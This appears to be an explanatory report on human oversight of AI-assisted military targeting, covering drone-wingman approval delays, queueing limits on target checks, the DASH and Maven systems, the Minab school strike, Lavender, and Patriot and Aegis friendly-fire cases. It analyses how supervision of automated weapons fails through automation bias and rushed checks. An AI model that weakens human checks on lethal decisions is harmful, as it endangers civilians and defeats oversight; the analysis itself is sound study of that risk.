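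The Air Force gave no measurements of the pilot's workload when it announced the October flight. A more informative test would have the same pilots direct one, two and then four CCAs while flying their own fighters, with some friendly aircraft among the targets. It would measure how long each approval took and how often the pilots approved the wrong target.

### Pilot, battle manager or ground operator

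The person who approves the shot doesn't have to be a fighter pilot. *Airborne Battle Management Demonstrated with AI-Controlled Aircraft* (Wylie, 2024) describes a Lockheed Martin test in which a "battle manager" aboard an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s. The L-29s then worked together, using simulated weapons, to defeat two mock enemies. The L-39 has two seats, so a battle manager can leave the flying to someone else, as in the F-4.

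CSIS compares control from the cockpit, from an AWACS (a large radar aircraft), and from a command centre on the ground. It concludes that the best choice depends on the mission. In a sweep for enemy fighters, the situation changes quickly, so the pilot leading the mission should direct the CCAs. In defence against missiles and drones over a large area, a commander in an AWACS or on the ground has a wider view and can coordinate the CCAs with ships and missile batteries. Command centres also suit most planned attacks on supply lines, but the cockpit is better when aircraft have to search for moving targets. For strikes close to friendly troops, CSIS would let the soldier who directs air attacks from the ground take control of the CCA.

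These conclusions are plausible, but CSIS reached them by thinking through fictional scenarios. It gave no figures for delay and did not assess jamming of the control link. It also assumed that both sides could still support their forces from space and cyberspace after a month of war, which favours a command centre that depends on satellites. A rough calculation can fill part of this gap. Suppose that the pilot is 20 kilometres from the CCA, the AWACS is 300 kilometres away, and an enemy jammer with the same power and the same kind of antenna is 100 kilometres away:

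| | Fighter pilot | Battle manager in an AWACS | Ground operator by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip signal time | 0.0001 s | 0.002 s | At least 0.48 s |
| Other work | Flying and fighting | Managing other aircraft | Could be none |
| Jammer's signal at the CCA, compared with the controller's | 25 times weaker | 9 times stronger | Depends on the satellite and antennas |

Signal delay is a poor reason to choose between the pilot and the battle manager. Signal times are tiny for both, and processing in the radios will add far more delay than the extra distance does. Even the satellite link makes little difference at long range, because earlier estimates for real links of this type put the round trip at 0.5 to 2 seconds, while the pilot in the example took 21 seconds to notice, check and approve a single shot.

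Workload can matter much more than distance. If four ground operators thousands of kilometres away each supervise one CCA, they can check four targets at the same time. Every CCA is then ready to fire after 32 seconds, including 2 seconds for the satellite link, whereas the last of the four CCAs supervised by the F-22 pilot flying next to them had to wait 78 seconds. However, this arrangement needs many more operators, and part of the appeal of CCAs is that a few people can direct a large number of them. Ground operators also have only the information they receive over the link.

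Jamming is the best argument for supervising from a cockpit. A signal weakens with the square of the distance, so in this example the jammer is 225 times more effective against the AWACS link than against the pilot's. Directional antennas and jam-resistant radio signals can narrow the difference. A satellite link may also resist jamming fairly well if the CCA's antenna points up and the jammer is below, but the enemy can attack the satellite or its ground station. The pilot's short link carries a risk too, because any radio signal from a stealth fighter may help the enemy find it.

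Control may also need to change hands during a fight. CSIS imagines a command post that reassigns CCAs from a group of F-35s to protect an important aircraft hundreds of miles away, which leaves the F-35s at greater risk. The CCAs must be able to identify whose approval counts at any moment. The new controller also lacks the understanding the old one has built up, like the drivers who had to take over from their cars. It is therefore much safer to hand over control between engagements than while a CCA is waiting for permission to fire.

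CSIS says that humans will "still be in the loop" when CCAs attack supply lines, because people will write the rules of engagement into the software. Writing the rules in advance doesn't meet the definition of "in the loop" used here, because the person who wrote them doesn't approve each shot. The Air Force's rule requires a human decision on each weapon release, whoever the controller is.

At close range, none of the three controllers has much time. In the earlier example, two fighters one nautical mile apart pass each other after 3.7 seconds, but a pilot who is busy with another CCA needs 5 seconds just to notice the request.

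## Approving targets found by AI and sensor networks

An F-22 pilot with four CCAs has to approve four shots one after another, and the last approval comes only just in time. A targeting network can create the same kind of queue for a whole headquarters, because it searches large areas at once and can propose targets all day. Most targets are on the ground and many never move, so the headquarters is seldom racing an opponent who is about to fire. But the network can easily find more targets than its operators have time to check.

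### How a targeting network works

A targeting network combines reports from many sensors into one picture, uses software to find targets in it, and asks people to approve attacks. Suppose that an army is hunting mobile missile launchers. The work might go like this:

1. A satellite photographs a lorry-sized object under some trees, a drone films it ten minutes later, and a listening station picks up a military radio nearby.
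2. Software merges the three reports into one object on the map because their times and positions fit together. If it fails to merge them, the operators may get the same target three times.
3. An image-recognition program labels the object a missile launcher and gives a score for how closely it matches.
4. The software ranks the launcher against other targets, using priorities that the commander has set.
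5. It proposes a weapon that is available, within range, and fast enough to arrive before the launcher leaves.
6. A person checks the proposal and approves or rejects it.

When analysts did the middle steps by hand, a team might watch drone video for hours and find a handful of targets, so the officer who approved attacks rarely had a backlog. Software can do these steps in seconds, so the number of attacks can depend on how fast people approve them. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the US Air Force's experiments with such software, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision. He added that the experiments produce a great number of decisions, and that this "happens faster and faster".

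### A queue for approval

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly a backlog can build up. Its simplest model gives the average time between a proposal and a decision:

mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (approval rate − arrival rate)

Suppose an officer needs 20 seconds on average to check a target, so she can approve or reject three a minute. If the network proposes two a minute, the average time from proposal to decision is 1 ÷ (3 − 2) = 1 minute, made up of 40 seconds of waiting and 20 of checking. If it proposes 2.7 a minute, the average is 1 ÷ (3 − 2.7) = 3.33 minutes. A 35 per cent increase in targets has more than tripled the average time for each one. At 2.9 a minute the average is ten minutes, and at three or more the queue keeps growing.

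Targets have to wait even though the officer checks them faster, on average, than the network finds them. They arrive irregularly, and some take longer to check than others. She can't work ahead during quiet periods because the network hasn't found the next targets yet.

The model assumes that one officer checks targets in order, that they arrive at random and independently, and that none leaves the queue before it is checked. It also assumes that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones, and that the rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. Most of these assumptions fail in a real headquarters. A drone that flies over a camp may find ten vehicles at once, which lengthens the queue. More uniform checks shorten it, and if every check took exactly 20 seconds, the two averages would be 40 and 110 seconds instead of 60 and 200.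 The figures are therefore rough, but with either variable or fixed checking times, the delay rises steeply as the officer nears her limit.

An average also hides the targets that wait longest. In the same model, the share of targets still undecided after t minutes is:

share undecided = e^(−(approval rate − arrival rate) × t)

Suppose that a launcher stays in the open for five minutes after the network proposes it, and the weapon needs two minutes to get there. The officer then has to decide within three minutes, and the last column shows how often she would be too late. (The row with two officers uses a longer formula from the same theory.)

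| | Time each officer is busy | Average time to a decision | Undecided after 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 targets a minute, 20 s per check | 67% | 60 s | 5% |
| 2.7 targets a minute, 20 s per check | 90% | 200 s | 41% |
| 2.7 a minute, 20 s per check, two officers | 45% | 25 s | Under 0.1% |
| 2.7 a minute, 15 s per check | 68% | 46 s | 2% |

A commander with too many targets in the queue can add approvers, reduce the number of proposals or spend less time on each. A second officer sharing the queue cuts the average delay from 200 seconds to 25, because the two are rarely both busy. But the second officer needs the same training and authority, and armed forces often buy such software to use fewer people.

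To cut proposals from 2.7 a minute to 2, the commander could set the software to show only targets with higher scores, though this would hide some real ones. More accurate software could reduce the number of proposals without hiding real targets. If 60 per cent of 2.7 proposals a minute are correct, the officer receives about 1.6 real targets and 1.1 mistakes a minute. Software that is right 90 per cent of the time could deliver the same number of real targets in 1.8 proposals a minute. The average time would fall to 50 seconds, even with the officer checking each proposal as carefully as before.

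Cutting each check from 20 seconds to 15 is the most tempting option because it needs no extra staff and discards no targets. It reduces the average time from 200 seconds to 46, but the formula doesn't account for any mistakes the officer would have caught in the last five seconds. She may also start to hurry without being ordered to, because the list on her screen keeps growing.

### The DASH experiments

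The US Air Force has tested how much AI can speed up this kind of work in a series of two-week events in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At each event, programmers sit with battle managers and build tools for one small part of the job.

DASH 1, in mid-2025, focused on recognising which objects in the picture call for action. Operators worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with prototype AI tools, according to ExecutiveGov. The U.S. Air Force reported Finney's complaint that existing systems put the burden of complex decisions "entirely on the human". Decision-making sped up "seven-fold", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because operators who have just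 finished one scenario are likely to be quicker at a similar one.

DASH 2 moved on to choosing the best available weapon against an already identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. The developers watched crews work without AI, built tools, and then compared crews with and without them. In an official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, Henley reports that the software gave recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people alone. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

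An officer with 20 problems has only 20 choices to make and doesn't need to review all of those 6,000 solutions, which would take more than 33 hours at 20 seconds each. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, told DefenseScoop that the software ranked its recommendations, so an officer could look at the best two or three for each problem. The number of options is a poor measure of progress, because adding options leaves the officer with the same number of decisions and makes her depend more on how the software ranks them.

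In DASH 2, the software was about as accurate as people. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. The developers had only two weeks, so the tools would probably improve quickly. At 70 per cent, however, about 1,800 of the solutions would be unusable if a tool produced 6,000.

At DASH 3 in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators and several AI tools had to work out "courses of action", such as plans for attacking a distant target or for where to send aircraft after an attack on their base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

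The comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical people. Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the operators' normal training and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Under pressure, people forgot the roughly 20 pages of documents everyone had received beforehand, while the software retained them. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the guidance changed.

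Planning is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process. Assuming for illustration that every step takes 19 minutes, the whole process would take a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save about 7 per cent of that time.

The Air Force's accounts of DASH 2 and 3 don't include how long people took to check the software's proposals or how many of the invalid ones they caught, the measurements that matter most for human approval. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that she expected to correct them. A person who has seen dozens of good plans in a row may check the next one less closely, a form of the automation bias that the next section covers.

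A further DASH experiment in 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that researchers collected data on the crew's workload, but it gives no times or error rates. Ohlund had said after DASH 3 that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### Maven Smart System

US forces already use a different system in war, the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It takes in more than 150 kinds of data. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares packages of strikes. The article also reports that Maven uses Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for attacking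 them.

The best-known claim about staffing comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, choosing a wrong target in an exercise doesn't kill anyone, and the comparison doesn't show whether the 20 people caught as many mistakes as the 2,000 did.

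The corps also set itself a goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. Twenty people would each have to make 50, which leaves 72 seconds per decision if they do nothing else. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) claims that the United States wants to carry out 1,000 strikes in an hour. That claim is probably based on the corps's goal, in which case it counts rejected targets as strikes.

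Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one targeting officer could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. These rates don't show whether the officer checked each target less and simply accepted what was on the screen, or whether Maven gathered information he used to look up himself, which may have let him check just as well in less time.

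How much checking the proposals need depends on how often they are wrong. Military Times, citing Pentagon data, puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent. Bloomberg reported about the same figure in 2024, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers. The figure for Maven may therefore be out of date. It also covers only the labelling of objects, and correctly labelling a building does not establish who is inside.

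The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much larger test. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the same period, according to a Washington Post report that Military Times cites. The published figures don't show that the software found all the targets, or that people would have found fewer without it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

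### The school in Minab

On the first day of that war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives a toll of at least 168.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International examined satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the compound had appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Reuters found that the school had its own website. Anyone who checked recent public information about the building could have discovered that it was a school.

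There is also strong evidence that the United States fired the missiles, although it has not publicly accepted responsibility. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission's report is not binding on any court.

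The evidence about why the mistake happened is weaker. It comes mainly from unnamed officials who took part in a Pentagon investigation, and the Pentagon has been slow to publish the result. In October its leaders intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The officials from the investigation described several failures to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times carried:

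- The main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019, but recorded them in a separate system that did not feed the database.
- The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to settle the list of targets.
- Staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the list-building that had taken hours in earlier conflicts.
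- Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in that data, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. It has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. The feature shows that software can do a check that some staff thought it was already doing, though it doesn't prove that the old version malfunctioned.

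Nobody has established that AI chose the school. The officials say the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame because they had maintained the outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that this was a strike on given coordinates and not an AI malfunction, though he had no inside knowledge.

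Others put more weight on speed. Hehir, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for binding rules on such weapons, accepts that most accounts blame human error, but argues that the strike shows the danger of acting quickly on faulty intelligence. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US House of Representatives held the hearing shortly before Bloomberg published the investigators' account. The commission cannot pass laws or settle who was at fault. The testimony is better evidence of what critics fear about AI targeting in general than of what happened in Minab.

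A slower process would have saved the school only if someone had used the time to check new evidence. A recent satellite image might have led an officer to stop the strike within five minutes, but an hour spent rereading the same database entry probably would not have. Such mistakes happened long before AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American planners misidentified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases they relied on to catch such errors didn't have the embassy's current address.

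Speed could still have contributed, because the rush left fewer chances to recheck the target and because a target on a tidy, ranked list can look as though somebody has already checked it. On the officials' account, then, the stale record was the root cause of the error, and the haste made it harder to catch. It is unclear from their account how much of that haste came from the software and how much from the order to hit so many targets at once.

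### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

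One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. This check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone. If the 10 per cent figure is right, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who did not belong on it.

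The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it is lawful.

The officers and the military disagree about what Lavender does. Their accounts conflict less over the 20 seconds, because officers can skip an independent examination that the army requires. Hehir writes more broadly that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on each target, but doesn't say how many did so or how often. The testimony is serious evidence that some officers worked this way during part of the war. It doesn't establish how long the typical check took, and the military has not published records that would show this.

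The officer also said that he handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes. If his account is accurate, the number of approvals alone would have left him time to check each target for much longer. The queue model can't explain such short checks. More likely, his superiors wanted results quickly, he had other work to do, or he believed the system had already made the decision.

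The crew of the USS Carney took about as long to decide how to respond to a ballistic missile, 9 to 20 seconds by their captain's estimate, but the missile would have hit the ship if they had waited. Most of the people on Lavender's alleged list posed no threat within seconds. According to Abraham, the military often attacked them at home, where they might be for hours.

### Which step limits the number of attacks

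Approval limits the number of attacks only if it is the slowest step. When targets pass through several steps in turn, the output can't exceed the capacity of the slowest one. The table shows a headquarters with made-up numbers:

| Step | Resources | Time per target | Most targets an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing targets | Software | 30 s | 120 |
| Checking the intelligence | 12 analysts | 2 hours | 6 |
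| Legal review | 3 lawyers | 10 minutes | 18 |
| Final approval | 1 commander | 20 s | 180 |
| Attacking | Aircraft and missiles | Varies | 40 |

This headquarters can attack six targets an hour, and it would still attack six if the commander took 10 seconds to approve each one instead of 20. If the analysts spent only ten minutes on each target, they could check 72 an hour, but the lawyers could review only 18. If software drafted the legal reviews and a lawyer needed only four minutes to read each one, the lawyers could handle 45, but there would be enough aircraft and missiles to attack only 40. The final approval is never the limit in this example. To go from 6 attacks an hour to 40, the headquarters has to speed up the steps in which people find mistakes.

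On the first day of the Iran war, the time needed to check intelligence more likely limited the pace of strikes than the time needed for a commander's approval. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of 1,000 targets would finish in under six hours, but two hours of intelligence checking per target would take 2,000 hours. Fifty analysts could do that in a 40-hour week, and they could check buildings before the war started. Centcom's civilian-protection team would have needed five weeks when it had ten people, and about a year after cuts left it with one.

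The planners had a real reason to hurry, because they wanted to surprise Iran's forces and paralyse them before Iran could respond. That can explain why so many missiles had to arrive at nearly the same time, but not why the checks had to happen in the same few days, unless the planners had only just learned of the targets. The Minab site had been in the database for years.

The supply of weapons also limits how fast a military can strike. An American destroyer has at most 96 launch cells, some of which hold interceptors to defend the ship, and it normally returns to port to reload. Even with a Tomahawk in every cell, 11 destroyers would be needed to fire 1,000 missiles. The pace of the war also suggests that something other than software limited the strikes. Hehir reports that the United States and Israel together claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days. The United States alone had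 claimed more than 1,000 on the first day, so the two countries must have averaged fewer than 1,000 a day combined over the next three. The software presumably worked as fast as before. The two countries may have run short of ready aircraft and weapons, or of targets worth hitting, but the totals don't show which.

Analysts cannot check a mobile launcher's position a week ahead, and if they need two hours, they will finish long after it has driven away. A headquarters that hunts launchers therefore has to settle most of the legal and intelligence questions beforehand, such as what the launcher looks like and where civilians live. An officer then has to confirm only that this object is a launcher and that nobody has walked up to it. At 20 seconds per target, this check can be the slowest step, and adding a second officer would help more than having the first work faster.

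## Supervising weapons that fire unless stopped

If a supervisor can't keep up with a weapon that fires unless stopped, its attacks go ahead, rather than waiting as they would if an officer had to approve each target. Armed forces have used such weapons since the 1980s, mainly against missiles, so there is a long history of people whose main job in an engagement is to stop the weapon from firing when it shouldn't.

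### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles at very short range. The crew decides beforehand whether the gun may fire by itself and sets the speeds at which an approaching object counts as a threat. In automatic mode, Phalanx searches, picks a target, fires, checks for a hit and moves on to the next target. The crew can press a button to hold fire. The gun does not check for the radio signal that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. During a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing the practice target. Both aviators ejected and survived.

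A supervisor has only seconds to stop Phalanx from firing in automatic mode. If it starts tracking a missile 5 kilometres away and opens fire at 2 kilometres (illustrative distances), the crew has ten seconds to intervene when the missile flies at 300 metres a second and 3.5 seconds at 850. The crew's most important decision is therefore when to switch on the automatic mode. Leaving it off is also dangerous. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died.

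Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. It automates jobs such as classifying targets and matching weapons to them (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). Before a fight, the crew writes rules based on a track's speed, altitude, distance and identification. In most modes, Aegis prepares the shot and waits for a person. In its most automatic mode, it launches at any track that fits the rules unless the crew blocks the launch with a switch. Aegis detects targets much farther away than Phalanx does, so a supervisor may have a minute or more to intervene, though far less against a supersonic missile that has just come over the horizon.

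Patriot is a ground-based missile battery with two modes. Hawley describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as an Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Operators can choose the mode and keep the launchers on standby or make them ready, but Hawley complains that once automatic mode is on, they have few ways to influence how it picks and engages targets.

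The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected would have been hostile, and in a nuclear war its designers could accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates in lower airspace that friendly aircraft also use. When the Army introduced it in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews had to engage ballistic missiles too fast for step-by-step human control. According to Hawley, their apparent success led the Army to trust the automatic mode far more than it should have.

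### Four steps in a veto

To stop a wrong shot, a supervisor has to notice that the weapon is about to fire, understand what it is firing at, doubt the machine's identification, and act in time. If the supervisor has an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, the chance of succeeding at all four is about 66 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Someone who has to consent before the weapon fires can fail at the same steps.

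People are bad at watching for rare events. In a British experiment that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, servicemen watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the 2003 shootdowns, described the supervisor's job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A modern weapon can sound an alarm before it fires, which makes the event much harder to miss. But if the alarm sounds before every shot, the supervisor still has to notice which shot is wrong.

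Someone who has only been monitoring a system may understand it less well than an active operator looking at the same screen. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer, then took the help away. Those who had relied on full automation were slower to decide than those who had worked by hand. They could still recall the basic facts of the situation but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed, especially if the machine had been choosing actions and not just presenting information.

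**Doubting.** Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the best-documented problem of the four. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer that was supposed to alert them to events. Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, even though their gauges showed them. Students without it missed 3 per cent. When the computer gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

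Supervisors find it harder to doubt a system that has worked consistently. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) had people monitor an automated system while they did two other tasks. They caught 33 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82 per cent when it varied. A weapon that works well for months is closer to the constant-reliability case.

Military versions of these experiments had similar results. Ericka Rovira and colleagues (2007) tested imperfect software for matching weapons to targets. Wrong recommendations hurt people's accuracy more than wrong information did, and the effect was larger when the software was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent. In a 2024 study, Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people label images as showing enemies or civilians and decide whether to order a strike. When a robot disagreed at random, most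 people switched their answers to match the robot's, and accuracy fell substantially. But the participants were untrained and the images were ambiguous, so experienced crews might do better.

Military training that only familiarises a crew with an AI system could make automation bias worse. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little experience trusted it too much, and those with more experience had better calibrated trust.

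**Acting.** The last step, stopping the weapon, takes little time if the supervisor has a suitable button and permission to press it, but it can do harm. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. An unnecessary veto could be just as damaging if the weapon is firing at a real missile.

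### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic request for identification, got no reply, and fired, killing both men on board the jet. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence.

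Several things had gone wrong before the crew had to decide:

- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it. The British inquiry thought it should have covered only the missiles Iraq was likely to have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit.
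- The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. These might have made no difference if the power failure had silenced all of the Tornado's equipment.
- The battery's own communications gear was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring unit's radio and had little information about other aircraft.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) mentions in passing that they had less than ten seconds, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But waiting could have killed the Patriot crew if the Tornado had been a missile, and their training had taught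 them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

According to the British inquiry, the crew launched the missile, which sounds more like approving a shot than failing to stop one. But the difference is small when a crew has been taught to accept all of the system's outputs.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

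By then, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave people another chance to check the target. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

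The standby order had added a form of consent to an automatic weapon, but it failed because a single command both prepared the launcher and released the missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crew had done what it was trained to do and probably never knew it had fired at an aircraft.

### Rare errors and busy skies

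Patriot also had successes in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. The automatic features had some value, and a crew that treated every alarm as false would have let those missiles through.

The two shootdowns still made up 18 per cent of the 11 American engagements. (Ding includes the F-16, so he counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent.) Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft only about once every 20,000 sorties. Each engagement carried a high risk of error because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

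The same arithmetic applies to any automatic weapon in a crowded sky. Suppose a more accurate system mistakes one friendly flight in 40,000 for a missile and correctly identifies every real missile. With 41,000 flights and nine missiles, it would produce about one false target for every nine real ones. If the enemy fired only one missile, about half the targets would be false. A supervisor needs to know these odds, because even with a tiny error rate there can be good reason to doubt an alarm.

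The Defense Science Board found that the identification signals meant to help crews tell friend from foe had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It asked for changes to Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control.

The crews also had little practice at questioning the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skills in keeping track of aircraft. The Army's inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills". Hawley had warned of these dangers in a 1992 paper, but after the Gulf War the Army reduced crew training and assigned less experienced people.

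After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that getting permission from the Air Force would often take longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. Iraq launched no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop, so the new rule was never tested during the war.

The U.S. Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. A 2004 Army statement also listed hardware and software changes. The results were mixed. During a test of new software in 2006, Hawley's team saw errors much like those of 2003, including simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. In 2017 he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script, and that training had not become much longer.

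### Iran Air 655

Requiring a person to order each shot does not solve the problem either. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. It was flying slowly and climbing, but they believed it was fast and descending towards them. The captain ordered two missiles fired when it was 9 miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, and all 290 people on board died.

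Aegis had supplied the right altitude. Ding describes two possible reasons why the crew got it wrong. Radar systems label each object they follow with a track number, and Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new one and assigned its old number, 4474, to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. If so, crew members who asked about 4474 got correct data on the wrong aircraft, which was descending. Or they may have read the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude.

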